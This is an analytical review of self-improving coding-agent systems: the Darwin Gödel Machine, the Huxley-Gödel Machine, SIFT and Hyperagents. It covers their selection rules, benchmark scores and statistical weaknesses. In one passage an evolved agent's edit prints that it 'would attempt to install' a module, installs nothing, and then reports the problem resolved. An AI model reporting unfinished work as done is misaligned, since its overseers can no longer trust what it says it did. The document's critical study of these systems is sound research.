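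A ten-point benefit would be substantial, but the evidence for it is limited. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3%. On 50 tasks, those figures fit scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. The greedy version scored 30.0%, well below all three, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference on Polyglot. But it is unknown how much the greedy version's scores vary, and they may vary more than the DGM's because the greedy version commits early. SICA's developers saw their own runs depend on first ideas in a similar way.

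There are no repeated runs of any version on SWE-bench. The greedy score there, 39.7%, is also hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of either 60 or 200. It must be an average or come from a different number of tasks.

A second kind of evidence comes from the history of the SWE-bench run, where the best agent's ancestors include two, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A greedy search would have passed over both. Sakana AI describes such weaker ancestors as instrumental in later breakthroughs. As with ADAS, though, one family tree is not enough to show that greedy search would have ended with a worse agent, and the greedy control is better evidence on that question.

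The drops may also be partly noise. The models answer with some randomness, and for a score near 40% on 60 tasks, one standard error can be as large as 6 points, so an agent as good as its parent will often score a little lower. Greedy search would then drop a good agent after one unlucky test, or build for a long time on an agent that had one lucky test. An archive protects against both errors, even if no path to a better agent leads through a truly worse one. The archive's advantage over greedy search therefore doesn't settle whether the space of agent designs is deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense. Testing the two agents at the dips many more times would help to decide this.

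### How much self-editing contributes, and the cost

In the version without self-improvement, the starting agent writes every edit. In the paper's pseudocode notation, the full DGM computes `child = parent.modify(parent)`, while this version computes `child = start.modify(parent)`. The archive still grows, and new agents still inherit better tools for the benchmark tasks, but the starting agent never uses those tools to write its edits. This resembles ADAS, which also has a fixed meta agent.

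The version with a fixed editor improved from 20.0% to 39.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.0% to 28.0% on the Polyglot subset. It gained 19 points on the first benchmark, compared with the DGM's 30, and 14 on the second, compared with 24. According to Zhang and colleagues, its gains came early and then tapered off, as one would expect if a better editor matters more once the easy edits are done. The shape of the curve is weak evidence, though, because there was only one run per benchmark.

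In the full DGM, 51.3% of the new agents on SWE-bench (41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) with the fixed editor. This compares the editors more directly than the final scores do. The gap would be about two and a half standard errors if the edits were independent, but they are not, because a good editing tool added early in the run benefits every agent descended from it. The version without an archive also produced 26 working agents, even though its agents edited themselves, so self-editing doesn't help when the search can't go back to an earlier agent after a bad edit.

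A full DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000. Much of the difference comes from testing. Evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost around $350, so testing 41 working agents would cost $14,350 and testing 26 would cost $9,100. Agents that reached the 200-task stage cost more to test. Evaluating an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5.

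The controls therefore ran for as many iterations as the DGM but on less than half the budget. For the cost of one DGM run, the version with the fixed editor could have run about twice as long, or it could have been run twice and the better result kept. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stagnates. That is reasonable if the cheaper method has stagnated, but only a longer run can show whether it has.

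### Transfer to other models and tasks

A search of this kind could produce a scaffold that works well with only one model. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by replacing the model in the best agents without any further search.

| Agent from | Tested on | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
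| Polyglot run | Polyglot, full | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot, full | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold, but it gained over 40 points in the evolved one. This was a larger gain than that of the model for which the scaffold had been evolved. Presumably the old tools had limited the newer model. The evolved scaffold also helped o3-mini, but by only 10 points.

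The Polyglot gains with other models are 1.3 and 1.2 points, each about three exercises out of 225. These are well within the noise, so they don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the improvements carry over to other models on Polyglot too. The Polyglot search seems to have found ways to compensate for particular weaknesses of o3-mini. Changing the model was also at least as effective as the whole search. The unmodified starting agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best evolved agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini.

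Transfer between the benchmarks was uneven too. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent evolved on Polyglot. Its search included no Polyglot exercises, and memorised fixes for Django bugs could not explain its gain. In the other direction, the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. This gain is small enough to be mostly chance.

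The tasks may partly explain the difference. SWE-bench tasks require an agent to find its way around a large project and change several files, so a search on them favors agents with good tools for viewing and editing. A Polyglot exercise mostly requires one new file, and agents can do well on it without such tools.

In a last test, the search used only the Python exercises in Polyglot, but the improvements carried over to other languages. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the one from the ordinary search and somewhat worse on the other languages, where it still did far better than the starting agent or Aider.

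### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The DGM selects agents for their scores on programming tasks, but its designers want agents that are good at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two are connected because self-modification is itself a programming task, in which the agent receives a repository and a request and has to make the change. Their key assumption is that higher benchmark scores indicate a better ability to self-modify. In its summary, Sakana AI presents this link as a finding.

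The assumption is plausible for the tools. An agent that can replace three lines without rewriting the file will make fewer mistakes in both a Django module and its own code. The full DGM's higher share of working children and its lead over the version with the fixed editor both fit this assumption.

Self-improvement also requires diagnosing what is wrong and choosing which change to make. In the DGM, o1 does this with a fixed prompt, so the quality of the proposals stays about the same as the agents improve, apart from the effect of having different logs to read. The evidence on self-editing is therefore evidence that later agents are better at carrying out o1's proposals. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify this fixed step as a bottleneck. They also describe as limiting the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task gets better at modifying itself, which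 they consider unlikely to hold outside coding. In their example, an agent that learns to write better poems doesn't thereby get better at editing its own code.

The Polyglot run raises a further doubt, even within coding, about whether the benchmark score reflects an agent's ability to modify itself. The agents used o3-mini for the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit their own code, so the score measured how well a scaffold worked with one model, while self-modification depended on how well it worked with the other. With o3-mini, the best agent solved about twice as many exercises as the starting agent, but in the transfer test with Claude, it solved 33.3%, compared with the starting agent's 32.0%. With the model it used to edit its own code, the best agent was therefore hardly a better programmer than the starting agent, at least on Polyglot exercises.

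The version with the fixed editor nevertheless finished 10 points behind the full DGM on Polyglot. The evolved agents may have become better at editing in ways that Polyglot doesn't measure. The Polyglot agent's 24.5% on SWE-bench with Claude is weak evidence for this, because tasks that involve a whole repository are closer to self-modification. The control may also have had an unlucky run. Either way, the Polyglot score was a poor measure of the ability the search was supposed to build.

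An agent's score can also be a poor guide to its value as a parent. Suppose one edit hard-codes a long workflow that suits bug reports. It may raise the score at once but make every later edit harder. Another edit, which splits the agent's code into clean modules, may make later edits easier without changing the score. In a Gödel machine, the utility in the target theorem includes a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, so the modular edit would get credit for them. The DGM's benchmark doesn't measure these effects. The archive keeps the modular agent available, but the selection rule gives it no advantage when its descendants turn out well. Each working child makes the search less likely to choose the agent again, whether the child solves 10% of the tasks or 50%.

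## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses its parents by how well their descendants perform. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, 2026) built it on the released code of the DGM, which selects parents by their own score and number of children. The group, which includes Schmidhuber, works at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. The first part of the name honours the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. Here, a clade is an agent and all its descendants.

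### How well a score predicts the descendants

Wang and colleagues call an agent's capacity to produce good descendants its metaproductivity. They claim that benchmark scores predict it poorly, a problem they call the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch.

To measure it, they ran SICA, the DGM and HGM, and recorted from the finished family trees the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then correlated this score with the number that each system uses to choose parents. For SICA and the DGM, they took this number to be the agent's own score. For HGM, it is the share of tests passed across the agent's whole clade. They removed the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant from this share, so that the predictor would not include the outcome.

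| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA's tree) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (DGM's tree) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade's share (HGM's tree) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no predictive power. In the weighted figures, agents count more when their prediction is based on more tests.

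An agent's own score has some predictive value, since all its correlations are positive. The clade's share predicts better in every column, but on SWE-bench its lead nearly disappears without the weighting. Each row also comes from a different tree, so the rows differ in their agents as well as their predictor. Comparing both predictors on the same tree would be a cleaner test.

Scores from small sets of tasks are noisy, which lowers the correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' performance even if true ability predicts that performance perfectly. A clade pools the tests of several agents, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. Whether the low correlation comes from noise or from a real mismatch between ability and descendants' performance, the score is a poor guide for choosing a parent, but more testing would fix only the noise.

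Two other studies compared parents' scores with how their descendants performed. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) took four groups of four finished agents and had each agent produce three children under the same editing procedure. The highest-scoring parent's children did not improve the most in any of the four groups. That would happen by chance about a third of the time. A high scorer also has less room to improve, so its children may gain the least and still be the best agents in the group. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), a search for new ways to train language models kept three parents in each round. The best descendant came from the top-scoring parent in 10 of 21 rounds, compared with 7 expected by chance.

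### Clade metaproductivity and its estimate

The quantity that HGM would ideally use is clade metaproductivity (CMP):

CMP(a) = E[ U(the best agent in a's clade when the search ends) ],

where U is the share of tasks an agent really solves and E is the average over the ways the search might continue. CMP depends on the remaining budget and on the rule the search follows. An agent with great long-term promise has little advantage when only one edit is left.

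Computing CMP exactly would require running every possible continuation. HGM instead uses the test results it already has:

estimate(a) = tests passed by the clade of a / tests taken by the clade of a.

Suppose agent X solves 12 of 20 tasks and each of its three children solves 6 of 20. The clade, X and its children, has passed 12 + 18 = 30 of 80 tests, or 37.5%. Agent Y solves 9 of 20 and each of its three children solves 12 of 20, so its clade has passed 9 + 36 = 45 of 80, or 56.3%. Selecting by clade therefore picks Y, even though X has the higher score of its own. Y seems the better choice, because its edits have so far produced agents that solve 60% of the tasks, compared with 30% for X.

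The estimate is an average, while CMP concerns the best agent. In the example, the best agent in each clade solved 12 of 20 tasks, so comparing the clades by best score so far would give a tie. An average can also favor the clade whose best agent is much weaker. A clade with scores of 20%, 20% and 80% averages 40%, so it ranks below one with three agents at 50%.

HGM reduces this problem by testing good agents more often. If the 80% agent has taken 40 tests and the other two have taken 5 each, the clade has passed 32 + 1 + 1 = 34 of 50 tests, and its estimate rises to 68%.

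### Choosing what to expand and what to test

Always expanding the agent with the highest estimate would give too much weight to lucky results. HGM therefore uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among options with unknown success rates. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f)),

where s and f are the numbers of tests that the clade has passed and failed. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. With τ = 1, the distribution describes a reasonable belief about a success rate after s successes and f failures, if all rates seemed equally likely beforehand. Its mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), and it narrows as results accumulate. An agent with few tests has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and a chance to prove itself.

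If X and Y were the only candidates, Y would win about 99% of the draws. If the draws used each agent's own counts instead of its clade's, X would win about 80%. In the full algorithm, their children compete too. Each child of Y has a higher mean than Y and a wider distribution, so one of Y's three children would win about 90% of the draws. A childless agent's clade contains only itself, so HGM evaluates childless agents by their own scores, as the earlier systems do.

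The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1, reaches 2 when half the budget is left, and reaches 10 when a tenth is left. A larger τ narrows every distribution without moving its mean, so the search explores early and concentrates on the leading clades later. *Beyond the Node* (2026) combines clade-level sampling with a similar narrowing in a search for heuristics.

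HGM also separates expansion from evaluation. SICA and the DGM immediately test every new child on a full batch of tasks, even if it fails the early ones. In HGM, each step either creates one child or runs one agent on one task. HGM picks the agent to test with a second round of Thompson sampling, this time using only each agent's own counts, so an agent that keeps failing soon stops using the budget.

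After N tests, HGM creates a new agent if N^0.6 is at least the current number of agents, and otherwise runs another test. This schedule gives about 16 agents after 100 tests and 56 after 800. If each agent were tested 60 times, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

When the budget runs out, HGM returns the agent whose Beta distribution has the highest value at a low percentile. At the first percentile, an agent that solved 3 of 3 tasks gets 32%, and one that solved 36 of 60 gets about 45%. HGM would therefore return the second, despite its lower raw score.

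This flexibility means that agents get few tests. A search with 800 tests and 56 agents averages about 14 tests per agent. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, object that HGM gives agents different random tasks, so some score well because they got easy ones. Wang and colleagues noticed a related bias themselves. HGM runs many steps in parallel, and easy tasks tend to finish first, which makes new agents look too good. They barely saw the effect in agents with more than 50 tests, but most agents in a search of this size get fewer.

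### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Wang and colleagues connect CMP to the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Their Theorem 1 makes these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's utility counts, and the machine earns no reward along the way.
- Utility is performance on a set of tasks, and the expected result of a test doesn't depend on when it takes place or what came before.
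- Proofs use none of the budget.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

According to the paper's appendix, the machine also has a complete set of axioms and full knowledge of the utility function. In this setting, the machine holds one parent and one child, and it can either accept the child as the new parent or keep the old one. The chosen agent then produces the next child, and at the end the machine returns one of the two agents it holds.

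According to the theorem, access to a CMP oracle, a hypothetical source of exact CMP values, is enough to implement the Gödel machine. Every later agent descends from whichever agent the machine keeps, so the final agent belongs to that agent's clade. The CMP of each option is therefore the expected utility of the final agent under that choice, which is what the Gödel machine compares. If a child scores 50% and its parent 45%, but the oracle gives 55% for the child's clade and 60% for the parent's, the machine rejects the child.

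This is a modest result, since anybody who knows the long-run value of both options can pick the better one. The theorem also removes most of what makes a Gödel machine difficult by assuming that proofs take no time to find and that the axioms are complete, which sets aside the limits that follow from Gödel's and Löb's theorems. The machine it describes can't return to a discarded agent, while HGM keeps all its agents in an archive. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a later system that reuses HGM's clade sampling, restates the theorem with the qualification "within the given search budget".

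The guarantee does not carry over to HGM, because HGM uses an estimate instead of the oracle. A score from 20 tests has a standard error of about 11 points, so it can easily rank two agents that differ by 5 points in the wrong order. More tests would reduce this error but would still measure the average of existing agents, whereas CMP is the expected best of agents that mostly don't exist yet. A branch may have done well because of one good edit that cannot be repeated. The theorem does not limit how much such errors can worsen the result. It also leaves testing out of the budget, although HGM's experiments measure the budget by the number of tests.

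### Results against earlier systems and human designs

In the main comparison, Wang and colleagues gave each system the same starting agent and 800 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 edited the agents and GPT-5 mini did the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder edited the agents and a small version did the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
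|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The SWE-bench subset has 60 tasks, so HGM solved 34 and the DGM 32. The Polyglot percentages correspond to 18, 16, 15 and 12 solved tasks out of 59, so HGM leads by two tasks there as well. Each result is a single score on tasks that also guided the search, and a two-task lead could easily be due to chance.

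The savings in computing time are much larger, probably mostly because the parallel steps keep processors from sitting idle while a batch of tests finishes. A search that chose parents by their own scores could run its steps in parallel too, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one, so their experiments don't show how much the clade estimate itself contributes.

*VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) varied the choice of parent separately, in a search for scaffolds that answer questions about videos. It compared a plain loop with loops that suggested the best scaffold so far (the greedy rule), random parents, or parents ranked by clade. On one benchmark, the search built on 32 different parents under the clade rule, 19 under the greedy rule and 47 under the random rule. None of the rules gave a consistent advantage on held-out questions. This is evidence against a rule related to HGM's estimate but doesn't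 test the estimate itself, because the clade rule used the best score in a clade plus a bonus for small clades.

To compare HGM with human designers, Wang and colleagues ran it for longer, with 8,000 tests across all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, the agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, above every human-designed agent on the leaderboard that used the same model. Because HGM had optimised the agent on these tasks, they also tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, excluding the tasks that appear in both benchmarks.

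On the remaining 207 tasks, with all agents using GPT-5 mini, HGM's agent solved 40.1%, the starting agent 34.8%, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, 39.6%. HGM's agent thus solved 11 more tasks than the starting agent and one more than SWE-agent. With GPT-5, HGM's agent solved 48.8%, compared with 48.3% for the best entry on the leaderboard in September 2025. That entry was SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the two differed in both scaffold and model. "Human-level" in the paper's subtitle means performing about as well as human-designed scaffolds like SWE-agent on this benchmark.

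*Mendel Gödel Machine* includes a more recent run of HGM with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 tests. The score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% on the SWE-bench subset and from 50.8% to 77.9% on the Polyglot subset. On part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 13.3%, below the starting agent's 16.7%. Transfer to a different model worked better, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the same subset from 45% to 70%.

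Some edits do less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues print one that they say lets the agent carry out several self-modifications per instruction. Reading the code is enough to see that the new function diagnoses errors, writes messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module" without installing anything, and then reports that it has resolved the problem.

### Predicting an edit's value before testing it

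*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a paper from October 2026, tries to predict an edit's value from its text. The scaffold is small: a system prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. Each run of the method has two stages:

1. The system generates 96 edits and measures how well each edited scaffold does on 16 tasks. It converts the text of each edit into 1,536 numbers with an embedding model, compresses these to eight by a random projection, and fits a linear formula that predicts the edited scaffold's score from the eight numbers and the parent's score.
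2. In each of 24 steps, the model proposes eight edits to agents in an archive of four. The system tests only the edit with the highest predicted score and then keeps the four best agents.

The paper compares this with HGM's selection rule at an equal number of tests. Calibration uses up more than 80% of the new method's tests, so HGM's rule gets to create 144 or 176 children instead of 24. The benchmarks are Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. These are the average scores over twelve runs, on tasks that neither search had used:

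| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Parent's score only | HGM's rule | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Prediction scores highest in all four rows, but its lead over HGM's rule ranges from 0.1 to 2.7 points. The paper gives a confidence interval for this lead only for GPT-4o on HumanEval+, where the lead is 1.92 points with an interval from −0.87 to 4.70. In that row, the lead over the version that uses only the parent's score is more certain, at 2.83 points with an interval from 0.65 to 5.01. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured scores, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34 in cross-validation.

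The paper's theorem concerns HGM's draw for an agent whose clade has no test results. With s = f = 0, the distribution is Beta(τ, τ), which has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4(2τ + 1)) whatever the edit contains, so HGM's rule can't distinguish a good untested edit from a useless one. This follows directly from the formula, but it doesn't show that a prediction from the text is any better. The situation also never occurs in the paper's experiments, which test each child before the next draw.

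Its account of HGM is inconsistent. The introduction and appendix describe a draw based on each agent's own results, which would leave out HGM's central idea, while the method section and pseudocode use the clade's results, as Wang and colleagues do. The experiments also fix τ at 1, test each child on a full set of 48 or 64 tasks, and return the agent that solved the most tasks. At best, they therefore compare prediction with HGM's way of choosing a parent, not with the complete algorithm.

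Fu and colleagues let a language model read the code instead. Their system, SIFT, shows a judge model the complete source files of a new agent and an existing one and asks which is better. It repeats this with up to ten strong agents and fits a strength θ to each agent such that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

This ranking, the test scores, and a penalty for agents that have already been parents often together determine the next parent. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6. Across 50 agents from one search, the judge's ranking correlated with the ranking by test score at 0.68. The correlation fell to 0.40 when the judge was given only the edits instead of the full files.

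With o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, and three further runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. A run without the judge reached 29.8%. Fu and colleagues also list SIFT's 31.1% with Qwen3-Coder above HGM's 30.5%, but HGM's figure appears to come from the 59-task subset and SIFT's from all 225 tasks.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of longer command-line tasks, the agent the judge ranked highest averaged 36.7% over three full evaluations. The agent that scored highest during the search averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent. The judge had detected that the top scorer's main addition, a tool for checking solutions, was switched off by default. In SIFT's best runs, however, the judge was a stronger model than the one doing the tasks, so the agents were not judging themselves.

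Predictions can also guide how an edit is written. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a model trained to predict which changes help gives feedback on draft edits in the Hyperagents system. In the median run, the system's descendants solved 17% of ten preliminary tasks when it revised no drafts, 29.25% when it revised every draft once without predictions, and 36.5% when it revised every draft once with them. Much of the gain therefore came from the revision itself.

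## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

*Hyperagents*, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in November, changes how the system decides what to edit, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how the search chooses a parent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), o1 decides what to edit using a prompt that never changes. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), self-improving systems nearly always use a fixed program to produce their improvements, so a search can improve its agents without getting better at improving them.

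A further problem outside programming is that an agent can get better at its task, such as predicting which papers a conference will accept, without getting better at editing code. Hyperagents address both problems by letting the agent rewrite the improvement procedure itself, as a Gödel machine could in theory.

### One program with two parts

A hyperagent consists of a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which modifies code. Both are in the same repository, and the meta agent may edit all of it, including its own files. DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H) is a system that evolves an archive of hyperagents.

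The first hyperagent is simple. Its task agent sends the task to a foundation model in a single call and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a shell and a file editor, and receives the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations, and the number of iterations left. Its one-sentence instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. But its editor can already replace a single passage of text, which the original DGM's initial editor could not.

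In simplified pseudocode, the two systems create a child like this:

```
# DGM
request = diagnose(parent)              # fixed
child = parent.modify(parent, request)

# DGM-H
child = parent.modify(parent, archive)
```

In DGM-H, `modify` includes the decision about what to change. Suppose a meta agent adds a step to itself that lists the most common errors in earlier evaluations. The child has this step but scores the same as its parent, because the step plays no part in solving tasks. The step can only help later, if the search picks the child as a parent and the list leads to a better edit.

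STOP had already applied an improver to its own code, and Gödel Agent could rewrite its improvement code while running. DGM-H combines this kind of self-modification with an archive.

### What stays fixed

The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls, within a time limit for each iteration. It cannot change the foundation model, the tasks, the evaluator or the total number of iterations. In the main experiments it also cannot change how the search picks parents.

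That rule resembles the DGM's. An agent with score α and n working children has the weight

w = sigmoid(10 × (α − m)) / (1 + n),

but the midpoint m, which was always 0.5 in the DGM, is now the average of the three highest scores in the archive. It therefore rises as the best agents improve. The table compares the two rules for four childless agents, first in a weak archive and then in a strong one:

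| Scores in the archive | Midpoint | Chances of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | Fixed at 0.5 | 62%, 25%, 9%, 3% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Fixed at 0.5 | 28%, 27%, 25%, 21% |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | Moving (0.2) | 45%, 31%, 17%, 7% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Moving (0.8) | 45%, 31%, 17%, 7% |

With a fixed midpoint, the search strongly favours the highest-scoring agent while all scores are low, but chooses almost evenly among agents once all scores are high. The moving midpoint avoids this by making selection depend only on the gaps between scores. This is useful when the tasks vary, because 0.5 can be a poor score on one task and an excellent one on another.

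Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the agents could edit the selection rule. It began with random selection, and at each iteration the newest agent's version of the rule chose the parents. In every run, the agents soon wrote variants of a standard method called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus to each agent's score:

bonus = c × √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) ),

where N is the total number of children in the archive, n is the number this agent has produced, and c sets how much exploration counts. Some runs also increased c when scores stopped changing.

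The resulting agents averaged 0.491 on the test tasks for paper review and robot reward design, compared with 0.428 under random selection and 0.532 under the handwritten rule. With five runs each, none of these differences was statistically significant. The starting agent scored 0.030, so random selection from the archive achieved about four-fifths of the handwritten rule's gain. The experiment's design may have held the edited rules back, because the newest agent sets the rule for the whole archive even if that rule is poor, and the next agent may come from another branch with a different rule.

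### Results on the tasks

The Decoder covered the first version of the paper under the headline *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. The two claims in that headline need different evidence. For the claim about tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the median score with a 95% interval. They computed the intervals by resampling the five results, and with so few results, each interval runs from the worst run to the best.

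On the programming benchmark Polyglot, DGM-H used the same models as the DGM and ran for the same 80 iterations. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, with an interval from 0.231 to 0.280, while the original DGM's rose from 0.142 to 0.307. The gains are comparable in size, as Zhang and colleagues say, but even the best of the five DGM-H runs finished below the DGM's result. The results therefore give no sign that an editable procedure beats the fixed one on programming tasks, although DGM-H reached its score without o1 and its detailed prompt about coding agents.

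The other two domains shared one search of 100 iterations, in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet edited the agents. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a major conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour, and a learning algorithm then trains a simulated four-legged robot to earn a high score. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new function to get the robot's torso as high as possible.

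| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM with its coding prompt | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with a prompt adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
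| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

These scores come from tasks that were not used in the search, so they are more trustworthy than scores on the tasks that guided it. But the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates what the agents learned. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, according to the November version of the paper. One later agent accepted 99% of the papers and was right about 49% of them, so an agent that always answered "accept" should score about 0.5. Most of the rise could therefore come from learning to answer in the right format.

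The remaining 0.2 or so is a real gain in prediction. At one point the search produced an agent that was told to be "rigorous and critical", which proved unreliable. A later agent had to list a paper's weaknesses from a checklist and then apply explicit rules for rejection. The median result beats the hand-made reviewer's 0.630, but the worst of the five runs fell below it. With only 100 test papers, each score has a standard error of almost 0.05. Zhang and colleagues also note that the model may remember the published outcomes of some papers.

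The robot scores are closer together but easier to interpret. The obvious reward function is based on torso height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which lowers its score at first. All five DGM-H runs scored above 0.348, and their reward functions almost always made the robot jump. An early edit helped by listing the simulator's valid variables in the agent's prompt, because agents had been writing functions with variables that didn't exist.

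In both domains, DGM-H significantly outperformed the version with a fixed meta agent, the version without an archive and the unadapted DGM. Its lead over the DGM with a hand-adapted prompt was not significant. On this evidence, the editable procedure can replace adapting the prompt by hand for each new domain, but it is not clearly better.

The large gaps in paper review partly reflect the scoring rules. An agent that failed a short preliminary test in either domain scored zero on all remaining tasks in both. A method that never repaired the answer format therefore got almost no credit for progress on the robot tasks, which made its good edits harder to find again. The version without an archive is also a weak baseline, as it was in the DGM's experiments. Unlike those experiments, these include no greedy search for comparison.

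### Measuring the ability to improve

A high score on a task can come from a good task agent, whatever the quality of the meta agent that wrote it. To test the second claim, Zhang and colleagues measured what a meta agent M can do with a given task agent A in k attempts:

imp@k(M, A) = score of the best agent that M produces from A within k attempts − score of A.

M stays the same during the test, so any improvement it makes to itself doesn't count. If M starts from a task agent that scores 0.20 and the best agent it produces within 50 attempts scores 0.45, its imp@50 is 0.25.

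Hyperagents from the paper review and robot runs were given a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The agent receives the problem, a reference solution, grading guidelines and a candidate solution, and must match the grade that human experts gave.

From each earlier run they chose one hyperagent by how much its descendants improved on it:

G(a) = average over all descendants d of (score of d − score of a) × 0.6^(steps from a to d).

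A child that scores 0.10 higher contributes 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06, while a grandchild that scores 0.20 higher contributes 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.072. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimate, this measure scores an agent by its descendants, but only after the run has ended. It also favors agents that start with low scores, since their descendants have more room to improve.

The original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the grading task. So did agents from the DGM runs with hand-adapted prompts. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.630. A sceptic could reply that the useful part was the inherited task agent, which might already contain better code for reading answers. Zhang and colleagues checked this by transferring each part separately:

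| Transferred part | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The best evidence in the paper comes from maths grading, a task the evolved meta agents had never worked on. Starting from the original task agent, even the worst of them gained 0.55, while the original meta agent gained at most 0.13 from the same start. The evolved meta agents had become better at improving other agents, and this ability was not tied to the tasks they had evolved on.

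The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the starting task agent again scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. A meta agent that reads the error reports can fix this immediately, while one that edits at random may not find the problem in 50 attempts. A further control could start all the meta agents from a task agent that already answers in the right format. This would separate skill at improving graders from the habit of looking at the results before editing.

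The code of the evolved meta agents suggests that this habit was part of the change. Nobody asked for the following features:

- A routine that reads recent evaluations and reports the success rate and errors.
- A performance tracker that stores the scores of successive agents and compares the average of the last five with that of the five before.
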